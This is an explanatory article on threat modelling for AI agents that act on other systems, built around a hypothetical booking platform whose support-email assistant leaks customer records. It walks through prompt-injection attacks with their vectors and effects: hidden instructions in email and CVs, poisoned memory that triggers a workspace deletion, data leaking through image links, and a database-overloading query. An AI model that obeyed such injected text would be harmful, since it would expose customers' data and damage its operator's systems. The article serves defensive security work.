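# Threat modelling for connected AI systems: how attacks and malfunctions spread into other information systems

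## Threat modelling and AI components that act on other systems

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong in a system, how it could happen, and what to do about it, preferably before the system goes into service. Engineers developed it for conventional software, but with some changes it also applies to systems that contain an AI component, meaning a model together with the software that feeds it inputs and uses its outputs. The changes matter most where the AI component can act on other systems, because an attack on the component, or an error it makes, can then damage those systems.

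*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models an attack on a solo developer who runs an online booking platform and lets OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, handle customer support email. A malicious customer emails a document containing hidden instructions, for example in zero-width characters that a human reader would not notice. The assistant follows the instructions, looks up other customers' records in the production database and sends them out. This can all happen within a single turn of the assistant's operation. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is based on OpenClaw's documented functions and default settings. The customer needs no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message. He does not have to break into the database, because the assistant queries it with valid credentials, as it does every day.

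### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces the practice to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Adam Shostack, a consultant and one of the fifteen, refined the questions over several years and defends their exact wording in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). Many people change the first question to "what are we building?", and he objects that this brings in everything the organisation has already built, which is expensive to change. He would rather have the app team look at the app and the back-end team at the back end. He is also wary of colleagues who worry about "compositional threats", which are visible only when the parts are examined together, because a team can act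 on less of what it finds as the view gets larger.

That advice does not fit connected AI well. The booking theft is a compositional threat, because a mailbox that accepts mail from strangers is normal, and so is a database that responds to its owner's tools. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* places the weak points of AI systems more often in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. A reasonable compromise is to keep the AI component as the subject of the threat model and widen the scope only to whatever it reads and whatever its permissions let it change.

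The remaining questions need less adjustment. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so people can speak without first settling what counts as a threat, and it also covers accidents. Shostack points out that a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else, so the response need not be a technical fix. For the closing question, he prefers "a good job" to the Manifesto's "good enough", which he thinks suits beginners but draws attention away from the long term.

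### Diagrams, trees and lateral movement

Teams usually answer the opening question with a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five parts. A process receives, changes or redirects data, and a data store keeps it. An external entity is a person or system outside the team's direct control. A data flow is the movement of data between any of these, and a trust boundary marks where the level of trust changes. In the booking case, the customer is an external entity, the assistant is a process, the database is a data store, and the incoming email and the database query are data flows.

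Trust boundaries mark where an analyst should expect checks. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that a call crossing one often needs authentication (who is calling?) and authorisation (may this caller do this?), and that the receiving side may have to validate or block the data. Examples include the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and the boundary around a software container. Practitioners disagree about what a trust boundary means. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* takes three meanings from a paper by Laurens Sion and colleagues (levels of trust, assumptions about what an attacker can do, and where the software runs) and adds a fourth, in which the boundary separates principals by means of some control. Principals are parties with their own interests and authority, such as the developer or the customer.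 This last meaning is the most useful for AI components because the analyst has to name the control, and a boundary drawn without one gives no protection.

For the question of what can go wrong, one common tool is the attack tree, which Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, illustrates with a safe. The goal, opening the safe, stands at the root. Below it hang the alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place. Alternatives like these form an OR node, where any one branch is enough. An AND node requires all its branches. To overhear the combination, a thief must listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. The analyst then attaches values to the leaves and works upwards. If the values are costs,

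- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest branch;
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches.

An attack path is one way of satisfying an attack tree from its leaves to its root. Schneier admits that the analyst may always have overlooked an attack, and advises having someone else extend the tree.

Van hamme and colleagues put an AND node directly under the root of their tree for the booking theft, which means the attacker must both manipulate the model's behaviour and get the data out of the system. The tree lists general techniques below these two objectives, and below the techniques it lists the specific openings in this deployment, such as the support mailbox. Because the attacker needs both objectives, defenders can prevent the theft by blocking every way of getting the data out, even if the manipulation succeeds.

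Lateral movement is the spread of a compromise from the first affected system to others. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, defines it more narrowly as the techniques adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. These techniques include exploiting a flaw in a remote service, logging in with someone's valid account, reusing stolen password hashes or access tokens, and planting malicious files in shared storage for others to open. In most of these, the attacker obtains either a credential or a foothold on the next machine.

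### How an agent works

An agent is an AI component that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. The language model at its centre only takes in text (and, for some models, images or sound) and produces text, while the surrounding software does everything else.

That software first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may add passages found by searching a document collection (retrieval) and notes saved from earlier sessions (the agent's memory). The model then produces an output from this prompt. If the output contains a tool call, such as a request to run a database query, the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The booking developer's assistant can run shell commands, browse the web, edit files, send messages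 and write to long-term memory without a human confirming each call.

In every tool call, an agent uses authority delegated to it by a user or an organisation. The assistant's workspace contains a file with the production database credentials, so its queries carry valid credentials whether the developer or a stranger's email prompted them. This is why Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. Prompt assembly combines text from parties with very different levels of authority, and afterwards the system may have no reliable record of who wrote what.

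### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the term to September 2022 and distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker plants them in a web page, document or email that the application later reads, and the user is the victim. One such page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

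*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score a CV against the requirements of a job. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview.

The title of his article refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next, and nothing marks some tokens as instructions and others as material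 to work on. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, wrap outside content in markers, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C thinks these measures impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, so they make attacks harder without ruling them out. He considers it very possible that nobody will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof. But Van hamme and colleagues likewise conclude from the research on defences that existing measures make a successful injection less likely without ruling it out. Brodt and colleagues also reject the database comparison, mainly because the consequences differ. An injected database command usually does its harm in the database, while an injected prompt can affect anything the application has permission to access.

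A model will not always act on text that an attacker gets into its prompt, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. The attacker may also need a jailbreak, a technique for getting past that training. Brodt and colleagues count jailbreaking as one of seven stages in such attacks, but add that injection alone may be enough when the model would perform the requested action anyway. The booking assistant, for example, is designed to look up bookings and send emails.

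### The confused deputy

The pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) contains a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operators gave a compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

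A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own legitimate authority. In Hardy's example, a compiler wrote to a file that its user never had permission to change. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and could not specify which it was using for a given write.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler holds a separate one for the statistics, so the mix-up cannot arise. David C doubts that a language model can be fixed so cleanly and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler's programmers could specify in the code on whose behalf each write was made, but an agent often relies on the model to decide this from the same prompt that contains the attacker's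 text.

In the booking case, the attack passes every check. The mail server correctly accepts the customer's message, the database accepts the assistant's genuine credentials, and the assistant sends its outgoing message through a channel that the developer set up for that purpose. The customer has stolen no password, opened no new network route, and controls neither the assistant's computer nor the database server, so the theft fits MITRE's definition of lateral movement poorly. Yet the attack still spreads from a mailbox to a database and out again, along a path that an analyst who looks only for stolen credentials and open ports will miss. The developer and the customer are separate principals, but the boundary between them lies within the prompt, where no reliable control enforces it.

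### Three starting points

Harm can start with an attack on the AI component or with a failure in the conventional software around it. An intruder who gets into the developer's workstation through ordinary malware can read the database credentials from their file and log in without involving the model, or can alter the notes that the assistant loads as memory so that the assistant carries out the rest of the attack. Brodt and colleagues exclude conventional exploits such as buffer overflows, which corrupt a program's memory, from their account of prompt-based attacks, even where the final damage looks the same. The distinction is sound because different defences apply at the point of entry, but a threat model of the whole system has to cover both.

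The remaining starting point is a malfunction with no attacker. In another scenario from Van hamme and colleagues, the developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The assistant writes a valid database command but omits the condition "unpaid", so the command cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Van hamme and colleagues remark that damage to records on this scale typically requires an attacker in traditional systems. This slightly understates the risk in those systems, where an administrator can forget the same condition. The agent adds risk because it writes a new command for each request and runs it without anyone reading it first.

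Attacks and malfunctions can follow much of the same path into other systems. Once an agent sends a harmful command to a database, the database is equally exposed whether a hidden instruction or an error produced the command. *MATRA*'s trees for accidents therefore mirror its trees for attacks, with unexpected model behaviour in place of manipulation. The analyst can draw the shared part of the path once and connect several causes to it.

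### What changes and what stays ordinary security

The largest change from conventional software is that content can steer actions. Conventional software is designed to handle untrusted input as data, but in an AI component, as Microsoft notes, the same input can influence which tools run and what they do. Identical input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so the analyst has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe cases, and one passed test is weak evidence of how the component will behave. Tools and memory extend the reach of any failure, and memory can carry it into later sessions.

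Microsoft overstates the difference between traditional and AI threat modelling when it claims that the traditional version assumes risks can be mitigated completely, while the AI version limits the damage. The secure design guidance in its general advice on threat modelling recommends partial mitigations and tells designers to assume that attackers will get past some of their defences. Accepting a residual risk has also long been an ordinary answer to the third of Shostack's questions.

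Much of the threat model stays the same when an agent is added. The database still enforces the permissions of the account that connects to it, servers still need patches, and a stolen key works whether or not a model ever used it. An attacker who injects text gains only the powers that the agent already has. David C therefore estimates the harm as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the booking company, that means asking what an attacker could do with a command line on the developer's workstation and a login to the production database.

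## Mapping the AI component's connections

An analyst has to know what an agent's tools can reach before estimating what an attacker could do with them. A map of connections shows what the AI component reads, what it can change, and whose authority it uses for each action. Van hamme and colleagues describe the booking company's system in enough detail to draw such a map.

### The booking company's system

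The developer runs the assistant on a personal workstation and gives it instructions mainly through Telegram, a messaging app. An email plugin lets it read and answer support mail. A gateway process on the workstation carries messages between these channels, the language model and the assistant's tools (shell, browser, file, messaging and memory). The assistant calls the model, Anthropic's Claude, with an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller. OpenClaw can run some tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access, but sandboxing is off by default and the developer has not turned it on.

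The assistant's workspace contains the product's source code, deployment scripts and a settings file with the production database credentials and keys for third-party services. The assistant has no dedicated database tool, so it runs the ordinary command-line client in the shell. The web application, a background worker that processes payments and a reporting dashboard all use the production database, which is the company's only authoritative record of customers, bookings and invoices.

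### Six steps

The analyst lists the assets, then everything the model reads, then every tool with its identity and credentials. Next, the analyst marks what uses the model's outputs and where a person must approve an action, and draws the trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* also starts with assets, then recommends mapping the actual architecture, including how the software builds prompts.

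Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets for the booking company: API credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, conversation history and memory, the assistant application, the production database, and the platform's end users. The end users are included because the assistant can write to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controls the assistant could phish for their passwords through a channel they trust. Microsoft would add less tangible assets, such as user trust and the correctness of responses. These are harder to draw, but a dashboard with wrong revenue figures harms the company even if nobody steals anything.

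The list of what the model reads should cover everything that can end up in a prompt: standing instructions, messages, attachments, web pages, workspace files, memory, tool descriptions and the results of tool calls. The analyst notes next to each source who can put text there. Anyone can write to the support mailbox or publish a web page. If customers fill in parts of the database through the web application, a comment in a booking form could also reach the model as a query result.

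For each tool, the analyst records the account it runs under, the credential it uses, and what that account can do, which may be far more than the developer intends. The shell is the hardest tool to record because it gives access to every program and file that the workstation account can use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore bases its analysis on an agent's effective capabilities: credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens (credentials that let one party act for another) and any service that will act for the agent.

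Some consumers of the model's output are obvious, such as the database that executes a command, but others are easy to miss. According to Van hamme and colleagues, the Telegram app automatically fetches an image when a reply contains a link to one. If the assistant writes customer data into the link's address, the app sends that data to the server at that address, even if the developer doesn't click the link. The map therefore shows the Telegram app both as a screen where the developer reads the model's output and as a component that acts on it.

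Existing methods give little help with this step. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three AI-specific methods to a system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports for them. None of the three found a threat of improper output handling, in which another component uses a model's output without adequate checks. That category comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. The researchers studied only one system and matched the findings to OWASP's categories themselves, but the gap is still a good reason to trace each output by hand.

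The booking assistant has no approval points, since its tool calls run without confirmation. If a system does have them, the analyst should attach each one to the link it guards, not to the agent as a whole. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a clear way to draw this. It describes a program that reads agents' source code and produces a graph, drawing each guarded tool call as two arrows, one from the agent to the approval rule and one from the rule to the tool. In the paper's worked example, the graph shows that the rule covers the email tool but not web search.

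The analyst draws the trust boundaries last, once the parties and their powers are on the diagram. For the booking company, these boundaries separate the developer from customers, people who write web pages, the model supplier and third-party services. The boundary between developer and customer runs through the prompt, where a control cannot be relied on, so the analyst has to find the next point along the path where one could be enforced, such as the database login or the outgoing mail.

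### What a conventional diagram leaves out

Data flow diagrams can represent most of an agent's connections, but they usually show only the flows that designers planned, and an agent has several others.

An agent both reads its memory and adds to it, so a single box labelled "memory" hides too much. *MemLineage* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents through the origin of their memories, separates the store from the retrieval step that selects entries for the next prompt. The surrounding software can write an entry at the user's request, and the agent can write one when it judges an observation worth keeping. The diagram needs arrows in both directions because a stranger's email can lead to an entry that the agent reads weeks later. A document collection that the agent searches needs similar treatment, with a note of who can add documents and how the software selects them.

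Diagrams often omit delegated tokens. For example, a diagram may show a flow between an agent and a calendar service, but not the permission that allows it or the person who granted that permission.

The model supplier is easy to forget because the agent and its model look like one component. The booking assistant sends its prompts to Anthropic, and those prompts can include customers' emails and database query results. The supplier is therefore an external entity that receives personal data, and the assistant stops working if the supplier has an outage. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of their three methods had explicit elements for the AI supply chain, such as third-party machine learning libraries.

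Some connections form only while the agent runs, because they depend on which tools the model calls and in what order. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) explains that one tool may pass its result directly to the next, or leave it in a file, database record, search index or cache where a later tool reads it. Agents can also discover new tools as they work, by retrieving descriptions of the available functions and calling one. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security research, describes this process under two standard protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another.

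No analyst can predict in general which of these links an agent will use. Shi and colleagues argue this by reduction from the halting problem. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given agent would ever break its permissions. An analyst could then run the checker on an agent instructed to simulate a program and carry out a forbidden deletion only if the program finishes. The result would also show whether the program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

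The map should include every link that an agent's permissions allow, whether or not anyone expects the agent to use it, because permissions can set an upper bound on what the agent does. For example, an agent with no means of deleting a directory will not delete it, whatever its instructions. Shi and colleagues conclude that static permissions cannot govern agents, but their proof rules out only a perfect forecast of every agent's behaviour, not an upper bound on it.

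### Blast radius as reachability

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before it needs a new authorisation decision. This translates directly into a graph. Draw a node for each system, store or group of people, and an arrow from *u* to *v* wherever a compromise or error in *u* can affect *v* without fresh authorisation. Then

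*R(s)* = the set of all nodes *v*, other than *s*, that some chain of arrows connects to *s*, starting from *s*.

*R(s)*, the blast radius of *s*, is the set of nodes found by starting at *s*, adding every node that an arrow from it leads to, and repeating from the new nodes until there are no more to add.

The arrows have to include the ones that credentials create. *PRISM* (2026), a method for trimming agents' tool permissions, finds some of these by running the agent on reference tasks with full permissions and tracking the values that pass through its tools. If text from one tool's output reappears in a later tool's input often enough, PRISM adds an arrow between the two. This rule can only find links that the reference tasks used, so the analyst has to add an arrow by hand for a password that has sat unread in a file.

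The following graph is a constructed simplification of the booking company, which omits the browser and the model supplier:

- agent → memory, shell, message channel
- shell → workspace
- workspace → credentials file
- credentials file → database, third-party services
- database → web application, payment worker, dashboard
- message channel → customers

The first round starts from the agent and adds the memory, shell and message channel. The second adds the workspace and the customers, and the third adds the credentials file. The fourth adds the database and the third-party services, and the fifth adds the web application, payment worker and dashboard. The blast radius contains 11 nodes, although the agent connects directly to only three.

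Suppose the developer gives the assistant a read-only database role, an account that can query records but not change them. Unauthorised writes can no longer reach the database or, through it, the web application, payment worker and dashboard. Seven nodes remain reachable: memory, shell, workspace, credentials file, third-party services, message channel and customers.

The count falls from 11 to 7 only under two conditions. First, the assistant must have no other way to obtain a login with write access. In the published scenario, the settings file contains the production credentials, so changing the account that the assistant normally uses is not enough if the old password stays in the file. Second, the assistant must not be able to change the live web application. The workspace holds the product's source code and deployment scripts, and the developer asks the assistant to deploy fixes to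 staging, a test copy of the product. If the same scripts can also deploy to production, the graph needs an arrow from the workspace to the web application and another from the web application to the database, which the application updates under its own account. Adding these arrows brings the count back to 11.

Even where both conditions hold, the figure of 7 covers only writes. The assistant can still read every customer record that the role allows, so the theft by email remains possible. It can also overload the database. Van hamme and colleagues describe a web page with a hidden instruction to run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. The result grows quadratically, not exponentially as they state, so 100,000 bookings give ten billion rows. A read-only role permits the query because it changes no data, but it can take down the database and the three services that depend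 on it.

A plain arrow cannot show these differences, so each link needs labels for reading, writing, availability (whether the source can slow or stop the target) and authority (the account or person in whose name the action happens). The table applies these labels to part of the constructed graph.

| Link | Read | Write | Availability | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell → workspace | Source code, credentials | Files and scripts | Can delete files | Workstation account |
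| Credentials file → database, production login | All records | All records | Heavy queries | Production database account |
| Credentials file → database, read-only login | Records the role allows | None | Heavy queries | Restricted database account |
| Database → payment worker | None | False records can set off refunds | Worker stops if the database stalls | Worker's own account |
| Message channel → customers | Their replies | Messages in the developer's name | Support can stop | Developer's accounts |

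The labels also help the analyst trace which way information flows. In a theft, information flows from the database to the agent and then out through the message channel, so the analyst has to follow read links against the arrow and then write links along it. The payment worker's row shows why authority needs its own column. The assistant has no permission to issue refunds, but the worker does, and it acts on whatever the booking records contain, which makes it a confused deputy one step removed from the model.

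Authority is often the hardest label to fill in. A database log may show that a query came from the production account without showing whether the developer or a customer's email prompted it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, places only two papers in its category on how a service can identify the person and the chain of delegation behind a request. One extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many website logins, with credentials specific to agents. The other contains a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines verification for every agent after it. An unknown authority at one link on the map therefore makes the authority at later links doubtful too.

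### Where maps go wrong

A map can omit an agent because nobody told the analyst about it. Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how easily this can happen. They compared automatic inventory tools on 100 open-source projects, where AgentFlow reported 784 agents and three existing tools reported 141, 17 and none. The comparison does not measure how many agents a typical company has failed to document, and Wang and colleagues give no complete hand count to check the results against. It does suggest that an inventory tool finding no agents in a codebase is poor evidence that there are none.

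Inherited permissions cause a different kind of gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a list of the tools in the prompt misses the permissions an agent inherits from its environment. On a developer's workstation, these might include access to a logged-in cloud account or a key for the code repository. It also recounts a practitioner's report of losing a production database and its backup, both of which the same identity could delete. A diagram that showed them as separate boxes would have suggested two layers of protection where the company had one. This single self-reported incident shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Services that issue credentials deserve particular care, because an agent that can call one may be able to reach everything those credentials open.

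The analyst can also draw a boundary in the wrong place. Van hamme and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sandbox contains only the shell and file tools. The message tool and the browser run outside it on the workstation, so customer data can still leave by email or in a Telegram reply. An analyst who draws the sandbox around the whole assistant can easily miss this and conclude that cutting off the sandbox's network access would prevent any leak. The database also has to remain available for the assistant to do its job. A more accurate map has a separate box for each tool and shows where that tool's process runs.

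### Inventories in graph form

Software teams already keep software bills of materials, which list a product's components and dependencies. Several recent proposals extend the idea to agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on model weights, prompts and connected tool servers, and that a version number cannot fully describe how a model will behave. Its suggested entry for a tool server includes the server's permissions and last audit date, but the proposal is conceptual and has no working tool. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) focuses on delegated authority and argues that agents lack an inventory of what the system may do.

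A list of components does not show how they connect. On the same 100 projects, AgentFlow recovered 1,008 links, such as which agent can call which tool. Cisco's inventory tool recovered 22, and Trusera's recovered none. The paper's results for the third tool, Drako, are inconsistent. According to the text, Drako found no explicit links, but the results table lists 107. Wang and colleagues also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged as risky. They found nine risks it had missed, mainly because of custom code around commands and tools that the program attaches at run time. AgentFlow covers only Python programs built on five frameworks and excludes finished products such as OpenClaw, so the booking company's developer would have to work from the assistant's configuration instead.

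A graph built from source code shows what an agent could do. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds what the agent did in a particular run, using a two-layer directed graph called Agent-BOM. The static layer holds what exists before a run: the agent, its code, model, prompts, tools, add-on skills and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds the steps of a run, from outside content through goals, context, reasoning and decisions to actions and observations. Formally, the graph of a system *S* is *B<sub>S</sub>* = (*A*, *V*, *E*, *α*), where *A* is the set of agents, *V* the nodes, *E* the directed edges, and *α* a function that attaches security attributes, such as the source of a piece of content or whether a user confirmed an action.

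Agent-BOM has four families of edges. The first connects parts of the static layer, such as an agent and its tools, and the second connects successive steps of a run. The third links these steps to the static layer, recording when a step calls a tool or reads or writes memory. The fourth connects agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks or share memory. These edges capture much of what a conventional diagram leaves out, including links that form only at run time.

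An auditor queries the graph in four stages. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and ran the command. To investigate the deletion, the auditor starts at the suspicious tool call, then traces backwards through the retrieved memory, which an earlier part of the audit had linked to the attacker's message. The auditor then traces forwards to the deleted folder. Finally, the auditor checks whether the path meets the conditions of an audit rule, here that untrusted content influenced the call and that the effects exceeded the original task.

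Li and colleagues implemented this as an OpenClaw plugin, with GPT-5 as the model, and tested it on four composite attacks that together cover the ten categories in OWASP's list of risks for agents. Besides the poisoned memory, the attacks were a malicious weather skill that read local files and sent out their contents, a tampered message that changed the roles in a team of three agents, and a rogue agent whose instruction to send email without confirmation ended up in another agent's memory. They report that they could use the graph to reconstruct the chain of events in all four.

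This is evidence that the representation can express such attacks. It gives little indication of how reliably an auditor would find one in practice, because Li and colleagues chose the attacks, wrote the rules and report no error rates. In the weather case, they installed the malicious skill and edited the agent's memory themselves. They describe no test on harmless activity, so readers cannot tell how often the rules raise false alarms. Agent-BOM also relies on complete records that an attacker cannot alter, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that coarse logs produce an incomplete graph.

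For threat modelling, such a graph is most useful for checking a map the team has already drawn. If the recorded graph contains a link that the map lacks, the map needs correcting. A link that appears only on the map should stay as long as the permissions allow it, since the agent may not have used it yet.

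## Choosing a method and a threat catalogue

Once the team has a map of connections, it can ask what could go wrong at each point and along each route. A threat catalogue lists kinds of attack or failure that people have seen or consider plausible, while a method is a procedure for examining a particular system. People often call both "frameworks", which hides the difference. The booking company's developer can learn from a catalogue that attackers misuse agents' tools, but needs a method to discover that, on this workstation, the misuse leads through a settings file to the production database. MAESTRO's *Overview* presents its method for agents as a complement to OWASP's list of agent threats.

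A method suits connected systems only if its output can record that one threat leads to another, which even a complete list of threats does not do.

### STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE for conventional software. The name is made up of the initials of six categories:

- spoofing: pretending to be another person or system;
- tampering: changing data or software without permission;
- repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove who took it;
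- information disclosure: revealing data to someone who should not have it;
- denial of service: making a system slow or unavailable;
- elevation of privilege: gaining powers beyond those granted.

This very short catalogue becomes a method when the analyst applies it to each element of a data flow diagram. In the usual version, a process gets all six categories, data stores and data flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity gets spoofing and repudiation. The result is a table of threats, each attached to one element. The table has no column for what a threat makes possible elsewhere, so it shows how threats spread only if the analyst adds that information.

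Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover poisoned training data, unpredictable agent behaviour and interactions between agents. He overstates the gap for training data. Planting false examples in a training set is tampering with a data store, and an analyst who has included that store in the system diagram will consider it. STRIDE does not describe how attackers do this, but the analyst can look it up in a threat catalogue.

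His point about behaviour is stronger. When the booking assistant cancels paid bookings by mistake, it uses legitimate permissions without any attack, so the error fits none of the six categories neatly. Microsoft now tells teams to model accidents as well as attacks, including cases where users trust an output too much or apply it to something the designers never intended. A team using STRIDE has to add these cases itself.

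Huang finds similar gaps in other established methods. PASTA, a seven-stage process, starts from business objectives and the attacker's point of view, but takes more time and effort. LINDDUN covers only privacy, but it could be a useful supplement for the booking company, whose assistant constantly handles personal data.

### MAESTRO

Huang's own proposal is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in February 2025. The analyst divides the system into seven layers:

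1. foundation models;
2. data operations, such as databases and retrieval;
3. agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers build agents with;
4. deployment and infrastructure;
5. evaluation and observability, meaning testing and monitoring;
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers;
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, business applications and one another.

The analyst then works through a list of threats for each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, assesses likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and implements them with continuous monitoring. MAESTRO therefore contains a threat catalogue as well as a method.

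The search for cross-layer threats is the part that deals with spread. Huang names five kinds: supply chain attacks, lateral movement, privilege escalation, data leakage, and "goal misalignment cascades", in which one agent's distorted goal affects others that interact with it. In his example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the container infrastructure (layer 4) and gains access to a running agent. The attacker then puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), and the data corrupts the model (layer 1) at its next update.

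This is a real attack path, but MAESTRO has no notation for it, and naming a layer is a poor substitute for naming a system. At the booking company, a false booking record can make the payment worker issue a refund. The database and the worker are both ordinary business software, and assigning them to layers doesn't show which one trusts the other. Huang lists lateral movement within the infrastructure layer, so he recognises that threats can also spread within a layer. But the analyst still needs the map of connections alongside the layers to see where a threat can go next.

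Teams may also find MAESTRO hard to put into practice, even if they agree with it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes teams that read the framework, agreed with it and went back to their usual code scanners. This is one practitioner's impression of the teams they had worked with, not a survey.

Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June 2026, expands MAESTRO's layers from seven to ten. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which sets out the underlying architecture, groups layers 1 to 3 as infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; layers 4 to 7 as agency, environment and execution; and layers 8 to 10 as governance and accountability. Infrastructure was layer 4 in the original and is now among the lowest three, so a threat model that refers to layers by number should name the version.

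### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree starts from a harm and works backwards through the steps that could lead to it. These steps can lie in different systems, so the tree can show how an attack spreads without extra notation. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) adds an ordered AND node, whose branches must succeed in sequence, to separate preconditions from the attack itself. In a simplified tree for the theft of health records, an attacker must gain control of the channel to the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, before injecting instructions.

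Trees suit early design because a node can describe any step, even one in a component not yet built. But this freedom also means that two analysts may draw different trees for the same harm. Nagaraja and Bahsi observe that earlier work offers no systematic way to identify and align the nodes. A tree also covers only the harm at its root.

An attack graph runs in the opposite direction. It starts from what is true of the system and what the attacker can already do, and software or an analyst works out everything that follows. Let *K*<sub>0</sub> be the set of these starting facts. Each possible action *a* has a set of conditions *C*(*a*) and a set of results *G*(*a*). Then

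*K*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *K*<sub>*i*</sub> together with *G*(*a*) for every action *a* whose conditions *C*(*a*) all lie in *K*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing new. It resembles the calculation of a blast radius, except that an action can require several conditions at once. Suppose that, at the booking company, *K*<sub>0</sub> contains four facts: the customer can email support, the assistant opens attachments, its shell can read the settings file, and it can send mail. The graph then grows as follows:

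- Round 1: the customer can email support and the assistant opens attachments, so the customer's text reaches the prompt.
- Round 2: the text is in the prompt, so in the worst case the customer directs the assistant's tools.
- Round 3: the customer directs the tools and the shell can read the settings file, so the customer can query the production database.
- Round 4: the customer can query the database and the assistant can send mail, so the records leave the company.

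On a conventional network, software can build such a graph from known vulnerabilities and firewall rules. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that these details are often available only late in development or after deployment. Agents add a further difficulty. The step in round 2 does not depend on a missing patch or an open port, so a vulnerability scanner will not report it. The analyst has to write the rule by hand and assume that the model may follow the text. The finished graph then shows what could happen, but not how likely it is.

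### MITRE's catalogues

ATT&CK is MITRE's general catalogue of attacker behaviour and the source of the definition of lateral movement used earlier. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at a given stage. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 has been current since 13 October 2026. Its section on enterprise systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and its section on industrial control systems has 12 tactics and 78 techniques. The new version adds techniques that target or use AI, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

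ATLAS is MITRE's companion catalogue to ATT&CK for attacks on systems that contain AI. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one. MITRE added lateral movement to ATLAS in October 2025 and said that agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

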